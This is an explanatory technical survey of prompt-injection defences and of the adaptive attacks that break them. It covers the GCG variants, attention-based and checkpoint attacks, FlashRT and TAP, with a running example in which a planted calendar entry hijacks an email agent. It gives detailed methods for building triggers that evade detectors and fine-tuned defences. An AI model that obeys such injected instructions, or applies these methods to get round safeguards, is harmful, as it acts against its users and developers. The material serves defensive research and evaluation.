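# Testing prompt-injection defences with gradient, transfer and automated red-team attacks

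## Prompt injection, the defences against it and what an attacker may know

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its user or developer did not authorise. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page or document the software has fetched as a single stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts the model should obey. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to older security flaws. SQL injection works because a database receives commands and data in a single string, so a command typed into a form field can run. Early payphones carried control tones on the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller could get free calls with a toy whistle of the right pitch. Engineers fixed both flaws by giving commands and data separate channels. Language models have no such separation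 built in, and several defences against prompt injection try to add it.

An agent is a model that calls tools one after another until it has finished a task. Suppose an agent can read its user's calendar and send email for her, and she asks it to send today's schedule to her manager. One of today's entries came from a stranger's invitation, and its description includes an instruction for any assistant reading it to email a birthday greeting to a third person. If the agent sends the greeting, the injection has worked. The greeting is harmless, but an instruction to forward the user's inbox could be delivered the same way.

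In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the model will read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where instructions on a web page affected the model even when the page's visitor could not see them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the chat itself. For example, if a developer tells an assistant to write only to colleagues, a user who tries to talk it out of that rule is attempting direct injection.

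Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though the two share many techniques. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its maker trained it to refuse, such as help with a weapon. Chen and colleagues distinguish the attacks by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves two, the model's provider and a hostile user, while an injection involves a trusted provider, a trusted application developer and an untrusted source of data. The distinction matters for defence because an injection need not contain anything that looks harmful. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account, which is ordinary when the account's owner makes it and an attack when it appears in a document. A filter that looks for dangerous content will let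 such a request through.

### How the defences work

A defence is anything a developer adds to a model, or to the system around it, to make injections fail. The protected model is the model that the defence guards, and the trigger is the text that the attacker writes.

The easiest defences to apply change only the prompt. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues developed at Microsoft, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Its simplest form puts special symbols before and after the document, with an instruction to obey nothing between them. Datamarking marks the document throughout by replacing every space with a rare character. Encoding converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which more capable models can read directly. In Hines and colleagues' tests on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to answer with a single keyword, datamarking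 cut the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from about 50% to about 3%. They advise against relying on the simple symbols, because an attacker who learns the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) can insert them too.

Google's engineers later tested a variant of Spotlighting that inserts a marker every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes the benefit mainly to the markers breaking up the trigger's tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. If that holds for Spotlighting in general, the defence works more by disrupting familiar triggers than by telling the model where text came from, and a trigger that survives the disruption should get through.

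Another prompting defence, often called sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The assistant reads the calendar entries and then reads again that it should send the schedule to the manager. This helps if the trigger works by distraction, but does little if the trigger presents the greeting as a step the assistant must complete before it can send the schedule. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found triggers of this kind when they attacked twelve published defences for *The Attacker Moves Second*. They broke most of the defences in over 90% of attempts.

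Fine-tuning defences train an existing model further to try to make the model itself separate commands from data. In StruQ, a front end places the developer's prompt and the outside data in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens, and strips from the data anything that imitates those tokens. StruQ then trains the model on examples in which the data section contains an extra instruction and the correct answer responds only to the real one. If x is an input containing an injection and y_w is the answer to the real instruction, training minimises −log p(y_w | x), which makes the right answer more probable. Hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against StruQ.

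Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, identified a gap in that objective. Raising the probability of one label in a classifier lowers the probability of the few others, but a language model has countless possible answers, so raising the probability of y_w may leave y_l, the answer to the injected instruction, almost as likely as before. SecAlign therefore trains the model on triples (x, y_w, y_l) to prefer y_w over y_l. Developers already use this method, preference optimisation, to fit models to human preferences, but software can generate SecAlign's triples without human raters. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign keeps StruQ's delimiters and filter and differs in the training. OpenAI's models learn a ranked version of the same separation, called the instruction hierarchy, which gives system messages the highest priority, followed by developer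 messages, user messages and tool outputs. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe both direct and indirect injection as attempts to break that order.

Detectors, also called guardrails, are separate classifiers that label text as an injection or as harmless, without changing the protected model. According to Nasr and colleagues, Meta's Prompt Guard, both versions of Protect AI's detector and PIGuard are all small models of the BERT family, which classify text rather than generate it, fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) lists 86 million parameters for the first Prompt Guard and 184 million for Protect AI's models, which is very small by current standards. Microsoft's hosted equivalent, Azure Prompt Shield, returns only a label.

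A detector can miss an injection (a false negative) or block harmless text (a false positive). False positives annoy users and can lead someone to switch the detector off. Both errors are hard to avoid at once in the calendar example, because many honest calendar entries also contain a request for an email, and the detector usually receives the entry without the user's request. Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors cannot catch the plainer triggers without blocking far more harmless text.

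Hidden checks avoid this problem by testing how the text affects a model. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older method called known-answer detection. The checker gives a model a random secret key, asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows, and then appends the calendar entry. If the model fails to repeat the key, the checker treats the entry as containing an injection. An ordinary model sometimes resists the injection and repeats the key, so the check misses the attack. *DataSentinel* therefore fine-tunes the checking model to be more vulnerable to injection. Training alternates between optimising triggers that evade the checker while still steering the protected model, and updating the checker to catch them. Liu and colleagues report almost no false positives and at most 7% false negatives on existing attacks. They acknowledge that the method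 is less effective when the injected task is the same as the user's task, because the attacker then needs only to corrupt the answer.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MELON* that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request. MELON therefore runs the agent twice. The second, masked run keeps everything the tools returned but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt that calls for no action. If the masked run also tries to email a birthday greeting, the instruction must have come from the calendar. MELON converts the tool calls from both runs into vectors and raises an alarm when the similarity between a call from one run and a call from the other exceeds a set threshold. It stores every call from the masked run, because that run has no user task to finish first and may try to send the greeting several steps earlier.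 Only a match between the two runs triggers the alarm, so an injection that the agent ignores does not interrupt the user's work.

The last family of defences fixes the agent's plan before any untrusted text comes in. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) works through almost the same calendar case. The assistant plans two steps from the user's request alone, reading today's calendar and sending one email to the manager, and then carries them out. The greeting cannot go out because the plan has no step for it, but the trigger can still change the wording of the email to the manager. CaMeL, a framework from 2025, extends the idea by having the agent write a short program for the task, which the system then runs on the untrusted data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the program as a restricted form of Python,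 with a check on each tool call that depends on where the call's data came from.

Such designs are attractive because they do not need to recognise an injection, but they require someone to specify beforehand what the agent should do. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever her manager's last message requests, the untrusted text determines the plan. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, call such requests action-open. They found that attacks succeeded considerably more often on these requests than on ones that name the action, and they note that people typically give agents action-open requests.

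### What the attacker can see

How hard a defence is to break depends on what the attacker gets back from it. The table lists the three levels of access that Nasr and colleagues distinguish and the attacks each makes possible. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. An attacker who has them can compute gradients, which estimate how changing a given token of the trigger would shift the output.

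| Access | What the attacker gets | Attacks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights, the internal states and gradients | Gradient attacks, which use the gradient to choose promising token swaps; also everything in the rows below |
| Score | Probabilities or confidence values for each query | Search that follows small improvements in the score; tests of which words a detector reacts to; trained attackers with the score as reward; also everything in the row below |
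| Output-only | The final text, action or label | Search that counts successes; trained attackers rewarded for success; human trial and error; character substitutions; transfer attacks |

A search attacker is a program that proposes and revises triggers without changing its weights. A trained attacker is a language model whose weights are updated through reinforcement learning, based on which triggers succeed. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the trigger on a surrogate, a model they control, and then uses it on the target. They may have white-box access to the surrogate and never query the target before the attack.

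With score access, an attacker can see whether an edit to a trigger brought it closer to passing the detector. If the output changes from "injection, 93%" to "injection, 71%", the edit helped. A detector that returns only "injection" gives the same output for a trigger that nearly passed as for a hopeless one. An attacker with output-only access therefore needs more tries to get this information, so the query budget, the number of tries on the target, matters more.

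Real set-ups seldom fit a single row. An attacker can download Protect AI's detector and study its weights even when outsiders cannot inspect the model it guards. The output-only row also covers a wide range of access. Ma and colleagues let their attacker see only how many injections succeeded, while Wallace and colleagues often show theirs the defender's full record of actions and the log-likelihoods of its tokens, which is much more than score access.

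Papers use these terms differently. Hackett and colleagues call a detector "white-box" if it returns confidence scores or logits, the raw numbers behind the probabilities, so five of their six detectors are white-box, all but Azure Prompt Shield. Their set-up returned a label and a confidence value for each text, listed in the table as score access. Readers who take "white-box" to mean gradient access will overestimate the access the attacks needed and so underrate the finding.

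### What the attacker knows about the design

An attacker can know how a defence works without having access to its scores or weights. For example, an attacker may have read the MELON paper but see only the target's actions, while another may hold a model's weights without knowing that a second, masked run checks every tool call. Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowledge of the defence helps an attacker, using MELON with Llama-3.3-70B as the protected model. Their search attack succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time once the attacking program had the paper and the implementation. With that information, the program quickly found conditional triggers, which tell the model to behave innocently if its current task looks like a summary.

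Security testers normally assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence. This rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher must remain safe when the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Designs leak, and the inventors of prompt-injection defences publish theirs, usually with the code. A leaked design is also much harder to replace than a leaked key, because someone has to invent a new defence.

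DataSentinel follows the rule closely, since Liu and colleagues give their attacker the weights of both models and the template of the checking instruction, and withhold only the random key. MELON follows it less well. Nasr and colleagues observe that it implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing the neutral prompt, and Zhu and colleagues print that prompt in an appendix.

One could fairly object that these assumptions are too generous to the attacker. In the SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues assume white-box access to test the limits of their defence, but say that real attackers typically lack it. Ma and colleagues prefer an attacker who knows neither the defence nor the user's request, and they complain that the strongest published attacks often relied on human involvement, which makes them hard to repeat. Nasr and colleagues instead assume a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing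 power, arguing that a defence is not meaningfully secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

A defence that survives a well-informed attacker with gradients should also survive a weaker one using the same methods, but a defence that fails against the strong attacker may still stop the weaker one. The 76% attack success rate against MELON is therefore more damaging than the 95%, because the weaker attacker achieved it.

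### Static tests and the adaptive loop

Most defence papers have used a static attack rather than either sort of attacker. A static attack is a fixed list of triggers that somebody wrote before seeing the defence. An adaptive attack changes to suit the defence under test. A good static score shows that a defence stops triggers already in circulation. This is useful, and Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors help against opportunists. But Ma and colleagues point out that a defence can score well by reacting to surface features of the stock phrases. In their tests on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every static attack, but adaptive injections succeeded 28% of the time.

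The field should have expected this, because researchers who defended image classifiers went through the same cycle. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study that broke thirteen image defences whose inventors had already tested them adaptively. So even an adaptive test doesn't guarantee that a defence works, since the result depends on how hard the attacker tried.

Adaptive attacks differ greatly in detail but share a four-step loop, which Nasr and colleagues use as a general framework. The attacker proposes one or more triggers, scores them against the target, selects the best and uses what he has learnt to update the next proposal. AutoDojo's search attacker is a clear example.

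1. **Propose.** A language model looks at a ranked list of earlier triggers, reasons about why some did better and what kind of defence may be active, and writes a new one.
2. **Score.** The program places the new trigger in, say, the calendar entry and runs the defended agent on a set C of different user requests that all involve reading it. The score S(x) of trigger x is the number of cases in C in which the agent does what the attacker wants.
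3. **Select.** The trigger joins the list at the rank its score earns.
4. **Update.** The revised list goes back to the language model, and after a small fixed number of rounds the program returns the best trigger it has written.

Scoring a trigger over many requests reflects the attacker's position, since an attacker who sends the invitation cannot know what each recipient will ask her assistant to do. Counting successes across those requests also distinguishes a trigger that works reliably from one that succeeded once by chance.

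The other attackers carry out the steps of the loop differently. A gradient attack uses gradients to propose token swaps and scores them by how probable they make the desired answer. A trained attacker updates its own weights, whereas AutoDojo updates a list. Human attackers do every step by intuition. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence cannot count as robust if it fails against any version of the loop. A defence that withstands them all may still not be robust, because it has been tested only against the attackers who tried.

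### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Running the loop on an agent requires tools, data and a way to tell whether the attack worked. These evaluations most often use the AgentDojo environment (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) calls it a standard framework, and *SecPO*, a defence paper from October 2026, still reports results on it.

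AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack team, a bank and a travel agency. Each has dummy data, tools that read and change the data, user tasks, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Placeholders mark where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. A scenario pairs one user task with one injection task. In the calendar example, the user task is sending the schedule and the injection task is sending the greeting. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the data, for instance for a message sent to the attacker's chosen address. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as judge because a trigger that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

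AgentDojo launched with 97 user tasks and 629 scenarios. Version 1.2.1 has 949 scenarios, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and all the added ones are in the workspace setting, which grew from 240 to 560. An average over all scenarios therefore now depends heavily on office tasks. Papers often run adaptive attacks on only a fraction of the scenarios. *SecPO*, for example, runs its static attack on all four settings but its adaptive attacks on only 80 scenarios, none of them from the banking setting.

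Debenedetti and colleagues intended AgentDojo as a framework to which researchers would add new attacks, and warned that a static benchmark would be of limited use. But it comes with some fixed attacks, and many papers just use those. *SecPO* and *SecOPD* both take their static attack from this set.

The main figure to come out of such a test is the attack success rate, or ASR, and what it is a share of varies from paper to paper:

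- In AgentDojo it is the share of scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. If the tester tries several attacks on each scenario, one success among them can be enough.
- Wallace and colleagues also count an instance as broken when at least one attempt succeeds, so their figure climbs with the number of queries.
- Hackett and colleagues, who test detectors alone, report the share of altered samples that the detector labels harmless, whether or not the protected model would then obey them.

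A 70% from one of these tests is therefore no match for a 70% from another, even before any errors in the measuring.

ASR also needs to be reported with a measure of utility, because a system that refuses to do anything has an ASR of zero. AgentDojo defines utility as the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack, and also reports a version of this measure for tasks under attack. In *SecOPD*'s scoring, the user and the attacker can both succeed; for example, the assistant may send the schedule to the manager and the greeting as well. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises AgentDojo and similar benchmarks for relying on such yes-or-no checks, and argues that testers should examine all of the agent's reasoning and actions as well as the final state.

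## Gradient attacks on the protected model

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the usual way to attack a language model when the attacker has its weights. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it for jailbreaking in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), and other researchers soon used it against prompt-injection defences. GCG runs the propose-and-score loop that all adaptive attacks share, using the model's gradients to generate proposals. The StruQ and SecAlign teams both tested their defences with GCG, and SecAlign's near-zero attack success rate was a large part of the case for SecAlign.

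### How GCG builds a trigger

A GCG trigger usually consists of a fixed, plain instruction and a run of odd-looking tokens before or after it, which the attack optimises. In the calendar example, the instruction would ask for the birthday greeting, and the optimised tokens would make the agent more likely to follow it. The attacker also chooses a target, which is the text the model should begin its answer with, such as a sentence saying it will now email the greeting. The model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that begins this way will usually continue with the action.

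If x is the whole input, including the trigger, and y₁, …, yₘ are the tokens of the target, GCG tries to minimise the loss

L(x) = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

which is the negative log-probability that the model produces the target. A target with a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about 6.9, and one with a probability of one half gives about 0.7.

An attacker cannot adjust a word slightly, as one can brighten a pixel, so GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The model's arithmetic also works for fractional entries, so a backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry. If the gradient for another token is strongly negative, swapping that token in should lower the loss. This is only an estimate, because the gradient describes very small changes, while a swap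 takes an entry all the way from 0 to 1. GCG therefore checks the most promising swaps by running the model on them.

With the settings in *May I have your Attention?*, each step of an attack with a 20-token suffix goes as follows.

1. One backward pass computes the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. GCG shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which gives 5,120 possible single-token swaps.
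3. It draws 512 of these at random and runs the model forward on each altered trigger to find its exact loss.
4. The altered trigger with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step.

The attack stops when the model produces the target or after 500 steps, the limit in the original method. A full run therefore takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations of the model, plus 500 backward passes, to produce one trigger for one scenario. It still covers a negligible fraction of the possible suffixes, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens.

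In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to AgentDojo and used 800 steps of 256 candidates, or 204,800 evaluations. One run took about an hour and a half on an H200 data-centre GPU, although the target model had only 4 billion parameters.

Hofer and colleagues also had to deal with practical problems that chatbot jailbreaks seldom raise. The attacker plants text, not tokens, and the text may split into different tokens once it is inside a calendar entry. They therefore discarded any token swap that did not survive conversion to text and back, and allowed only printable ASCII characters. The position of the optimised tokens also made a large difference. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 30 tokens divided between the two sides of the instruction succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 8% when all were in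 front and 3% when all were behind. The StruQ and SecAlign evaluations put all their optimised tokens behind the instruction.

### Eight agent defences

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) chose a gradient attack to suit each of eight defences. They assumed white-box access to both the agent and the defence.

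| Defence | What it does | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | Protect AI's classifier checks what each tool returns | Multi-objective GCG |
| LLM-based detector | A language model answers yes or no to whether the text contains an injection | Multi-objective GCG |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model finds very improbable | AutoDAN |
| Warning | The prompt tells the agent to ignore outside commands | GCG |
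| Delimiters | Quotation marks surround what the tool returned | GCG |
| Sandwiching | The prompt repeats the user's request after the tool's text | GCG |
| Paraphrasing | A language model rewords the outside text before the agent reads it | Two-stage GCG |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Further training on injections that the agent had resisted | GCG |

Plain GCG was enough to attack the defences that change only the prompt or the agent's weights, because the attacker can compute the loss with the defence in place. Zhan and colleagues tested two agents, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Vicuna-7B. The target for the Llama agent was the opening of a call to the attacker's tool. The Vicuna agent writes out a thought before it acts, so its target was the start of a thought saying it would use that tool.

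When a detector protects the agent, an attack must also get past the detector. Multi-objective GCG minimises αL_attack + (1 − α)L_detect, where L_attack is the ordinary loss, L_detect falls as the detector rates the text more likely to be harmless, and α sets the balance between them. This works directly if the agent and the detector split text into the same tokens. Protect AI's classifier splits text differently from the agents, so Zhan and colleagues alternated between one step against the agent and one against the classifier.

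A perplexity filter easily catches the gibberish that GCG produces, but AutoDAN, a related attack, chooses tokens from left to right and keeps the text reasonably fluent. Paraphrasing destroys token-level triggers by rewording them. To counter this, the two-stage attack first finds a prefix that makes the agent obey, then optimises a suffix that makes the paraphraser output that prefix and the instruction unchanged.

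The tests used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool-using agents. Half the attacks tried to make the agent take a directly harmful action, and half tried to steal data. The Llama agent's model had already been trained to call tools. The adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defence tested on each agent. Zhan and colleagues did not test delimiters or sandwiching on the Llama agent. The benchmark's original attacks, which were not optimised, had succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% on the undefended Llama agent. Adversarial fine-tuning had cut the Vicuna figure to 12%. The fine-tuned detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the optimised ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

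The Llama result is more striking because the defended agent did worse against optimised triggers than the undefended agent did against ordinary ones. A developer who had seen only the 9% figure might have thought this agent was nearly safe without a defence.

Zhan and colleagues' test was easier for the attacker than a full AgentDojo run. They assumed that the agent had already fetched the poisoned text, looked only at its next one or two outputs, and counted a call to the attacker's tool as success. They did not measure how much each defence interfered with ordinary work, so their results cannot be used to rank the defences. Ma and colleagues object that white-box attacks cannot serve as a benchmark for proprietary models, and that the study mostly covered the simpler prompt- and filter-based defences. It therefore remains unclear whether training that separates commands from data, as in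 StruQ and SecAlign, would resist these attacks better.

### Attacks on fine-tuned defences

The standard test for StruQ and SecAlign asks a model to process data containing an instruction to print the word "Hacked", followed by 20 optimised tokens. Plain GCG breaks StruQ fairly often. In *May I have your Attention?*, it succeeded on 28 of 40 examples against StruQ's Mistral model and 23 of 40 against its Llama-3 model. SecAlign seemed to resist it at first, and its inventors reported almost no successful attacks.

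*May I have your Attention?* describes an attack, ASTRA, with a different loss. When a language model produces a token, each of its attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens, which determines how much each one contributes to that head's output. If all the weight fell on the attacker's instruction, the model would have no other instruction to follow. For a single head, the attention loss is therefore

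1 − (the sum of the weights on the tokens of the attacker's instruction).

A model has over a thousand attention heads and most hardly affect the answer, so the attack gives more weight to those with a larger effect. It measures how sensitive the target's log-probability is to small changes in each head's attention, averages this over a set of sample inputs, and drops the 75% of heads with the lowest averages. The attack minimises the weighted attention loss for about 350 steps, then runs about 150 steps of ordinary GCG from the result.

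The table gives each attack's success rate (ASR) against SecAlign on the same 40 examples, with the same number of steps and candidates. The tokens beyond the first 20 go before the instruction.

| Optimised tokens | Llama-3-8B, plain GCG | Llama-3-8B, attention attack | Mistral-7B, plain GCG | Mistral-7B, attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
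| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

One example is 2.5 points here, so the gap between 12.5% and 20% is three examples and could easily be chance. The 17-example gap on Mistral at 20 tokens is much harder to attribute to chance. But the plain GCG columns may matter more to someone designing a test. Adding five tokens in front of the instruction raised the unmodified attack's success rate on Llama-3 from 12.5% to 32.5%. SecAlign's robustness to GCG therefore depended partly on the trigger being short and in one position, and a real attacker isn't limited to 20 tokens.

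The attention attack has to store attention matrices, whose size grows with the square of the input's length, and it ran about half as fast as GCG. The experiment began with 50 examples but excluded ten that the hardware could not handle. The attack also needs a fixed target output such as "Hacked", but an attacker who wants to steal data cannot know beforehand what the model should write.

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, kept GCG's loss and changed where the search begins. Fine-tuning a defence produces a series of saved models, or checkpoints, from the undefended model to the finished one. Early checkpoints are still easy to attack, and each checkpoint differs only a little from the next. Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, finds a suffix that works on an early checkpoint, uses it as the starting point for the next, and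 repeats this up to the finished model. To save time, it skips many checkpoints and chooses which to attack by the size of the training gradient.

Checkpoint-GCG had success rates of up to 100% against StruQ and up to 96% against SecAlign across three models, with 50 examples for each combination of model and defence. Against Llama-3-8B defended with SecAlign, plain GCG succeeded 6% of the time, and only slightly more often when given as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG. On a more varied set of 20 prompts, each with a different injected instruction, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded 80% of the time against the same model and plain GCG 15%.

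Yang and colleagues also looked for a universal suffix, one that works whatever the user has asked. They optimised it on ten prompts and tested it on 198 others. It succeeded on 75.3% of them, while the suffix from plain GCG succeeded on none. This is the more worrying result for the calendar assistant because its attacker cannot see the user's request.

Attackers do not have a developer's checkpoints, so Yang and colleagues present the method mainly as an audit for developers to run before release. However, the checkpoints only help to find the suffix, which then works on the finished model without them, so an attacker who can find such a suffix another way can exploit the same weakness. Yang and colleagues found one way that needs only the weights of the undefended and defended models, both of which are public for many open models. They blended the two sets of weights in gradually changing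 proportions, (1 − λ)θ_undefended + λθ_defended, to make 51 substitute checkpoints. This attack succeeded on 18 of 20 examples against SecAlign's Llama-3-8B, though with so few examples the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%.

### Long documents and larger models

These experiments used short inputs and models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Attacking an agent that reads long documents takes much more compute, because the model must process the surrounding document for every candidate trigger. *FlashRT* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) separates the problem into time and memory. The forward passes that score candidates take most of the time, while the backward pass uses up memory because it stores intermediate values for the whole input.

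FlashRT saves time by reusing earlier computation. A model computes vectors called keys and values for each token, which it uses when processing later tokens. Changing the trigger doesn't affect the vectors before it, so ordinary caching already reuses those, but it changes every vector after it. FlashRT recomputes the vectors for the trigger, the user's question and the target, but for only about a fifth of the document text after the trigger. It chooses the passages that receive the most attention from the target and uses old vectors for the rest. The resulting loss is approximate, but accurate enough to choose between candidate triggers.

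FlashRT saves memory by computing the gradient from a random fifth of the document. An approximate gradient is enough because GCG uses gradients only to pick candidate token swaps. If 100 candidates in a row fail to lower the loss, FlashRT draws a new sample.

Wang and colleagues tested FlashRT on question-answering and summarising tasks with documents that averaged roughly 9,000 to 18,000 words. They placed the trigger, an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, in the middle of each document. With Llama-3.1-8B and documents from NarrativeQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, FlashRT needed 54 GB of memory and 17 minutes per example, compared with 165 GB and 46 minutes for nanoGCG, a widely used improved version of GCG. FlashRT's ASR was 98%, and nanoGCG's was 88%. The approximations do not explain this difference, because nanoGCG also reached 98% when it could restart after failed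 attempts and vary the number of tokens it swapped at a time.

They then attacked Meta-SecAlign, two models released by Meta and trained with an updated version of SecAlign. The fixed trigger in the table combines several well-known handwritten techniques.

| Dataset | 8B, fixed trigger | 8B, FlashRT | 70B, fixed trigger | 70B, FlashRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions that need several facts) | 14% | 98% | 2% | 72% |
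| NarrativeQA (reading comprehension) | 46% | 96% | 6% | 88% |
| GovReport (summaries of government reports) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The attacks took 9 to 13 minutes per example on the 8B model and 33 to 79 minutes on the 70B model. Earlier gradient attacks could not run on the 70B model with the four GPUs available. Wang and colleagues shortened the documents for this model and changed some of the attack's settings, so the attack's lower success on it does not show that the larger model is more robust.

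Making a model state a wrong answer is also easier than making an agent call a tool with the right arguments, and FlashRT counts an attack as successful if the wrong answer appears anywhere in the output. Even so, the results are bad for the defence, because changing only the attack raised the success rate on GovReport from 0% to 96% and 100%.

### Why gradient attacks fail on weak defences

A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search was poor, which can happen in several ways. SecAlign, for example, passed a gradient test and then failed a better one.

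The gradient may be a poor guide to which tokens to try. *May I have your Attention?* compares GCG with an otherwise identical version that proposes random swaps, on 50 examples with 500 steps each. Averaged over repeated runs, the two reached almost the same loss. Hofer and colleagues repeated the comparison on an undefended Qwen3-4B agent, and the random version did slightly better, with an ASR of about 33% compared with 25% for GCG. In both experiments, the attack still computed the exact loss of every candidate, so most of its success came from knowing the target's probability. An attacker with score access could do nearly as well, provided that the system reveals the probability of an answer the attacker chooses.

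The evidence is mixed. When Wang and colleagues estimated the gradient from only 5% of a long document, the attack needed more passes to succeed. Gradients evidently helped there, though perhaps not by much.

An attack may also fail because of where its search starts. GCG traditionally starts from a row of exclamation marks, and Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which its success depended heavily on the starting text. In *May I have your Attention?*, averaging over different random starts reduced the large differences between single runs on the same example, so a single failed run is weak evidence that a model is robust. The clearest example is a related attack in *FlashRT*, which plants false facts instead of an instruction. Against a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, nanoGCG succeeded 4% of the time, but 86% with restarts and a varying number of swaps.

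GCG raises the probability of particular words, which are only a proxy for the action the attacker wants, so the search can succeed at producing the words without triggering the action. Against adversarial fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues often got the Vicuna agent to begin with the target sentence, but the agent called the attacker's tool less often than this would suggest. With AutoDAN, the agent rarely produced the exact target, but the attack often worked because the agent began with a sentence that meant the same. Hofer and colleagues found that a plain sentence promising the action made a better target than the tool call itself, which is long and breaks if a single character is wrong. A poorly chosen target can therefore give a low ASR for an agent that a better target would compromise.

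Finally, the defence may hide the gradient without eliminating the inputs that fool the model. Researchers who study image classifiers call this gradient masking. Such a defence makes the loss flat or erratic near ordinary inputs, or adds a step that gradients cannot pass through. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Athalye and others, in which image defences that had seemed robust failed against attacks designed to account for them. Paraphrasing also masks gradients. The paraphraser outputs whole words, so the agent's loss has no gradient with respect to the attacker's original text. Plain GCG therefore fails, and the defence looks good until somebody attacks the paraphraser separately.

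It is harder to tell whether SecAlign's training masks gradients. Checkpoint-GCG found triggers that plain GCG missed with the same number of steps, as one would expect if the training had made the loss hard to descend from the usual starting point. But Yang and colleagues also applied their method to BEAST, an attack that uses probabilities rather than gradients, and its ASR rose from 0% to 80%. Masked gradients cannot explain why BEAST failed at first, so a bad starting point probably explains much of GCG's failure too.

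For image models, a common sign of gradient masking is that an attack without gradients beats one with them. This sign is of little use for language models, because Hofer and colleagues also saw it on an undefended model. Giving the attack more resources is a more informative test. *May I have your Attention?* recommends testing with random starts and a range of token budgets. The ASR against a strong defence should rise only a little as the budget grows, but the ASR against SecAlign rose steeply.

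### GCG compared with black-box search

If gradients help so little, a tester might reasonably use a search attacker instead. Hofer and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running GCG and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, 20 from each of its four settings. Ma and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that black-box search is superior. In TAP, a language model writes several triggers, a second model scores the agent's response to each, and the program keeps the best triggers and prompts for variations on them. TAP does not need the target's weights.

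Against the undefended Qwen3-4B agent, TAP succeeded 44.6% of the time and GCG 23.0%. When each attack had to find one wrapping for the attacker's instruction that worked across many tasks, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours for a single scenario against GCG's 1.5, and 2.4 hours for a run across tasks against 21.9. Going by its settings, TAP tries roughly a hundred triggers per run, while GCG tries 204,800. Hofer and colleagues conclude that an agent responds more to what an injection means than to its exact tokens, and that a language model is much better than a token-by-token search at inventing a plausible pretext. They add that Nasr and colleagues, who tried several kinds of attack on AgentDojo, also got their weakest results from gradient attacks.

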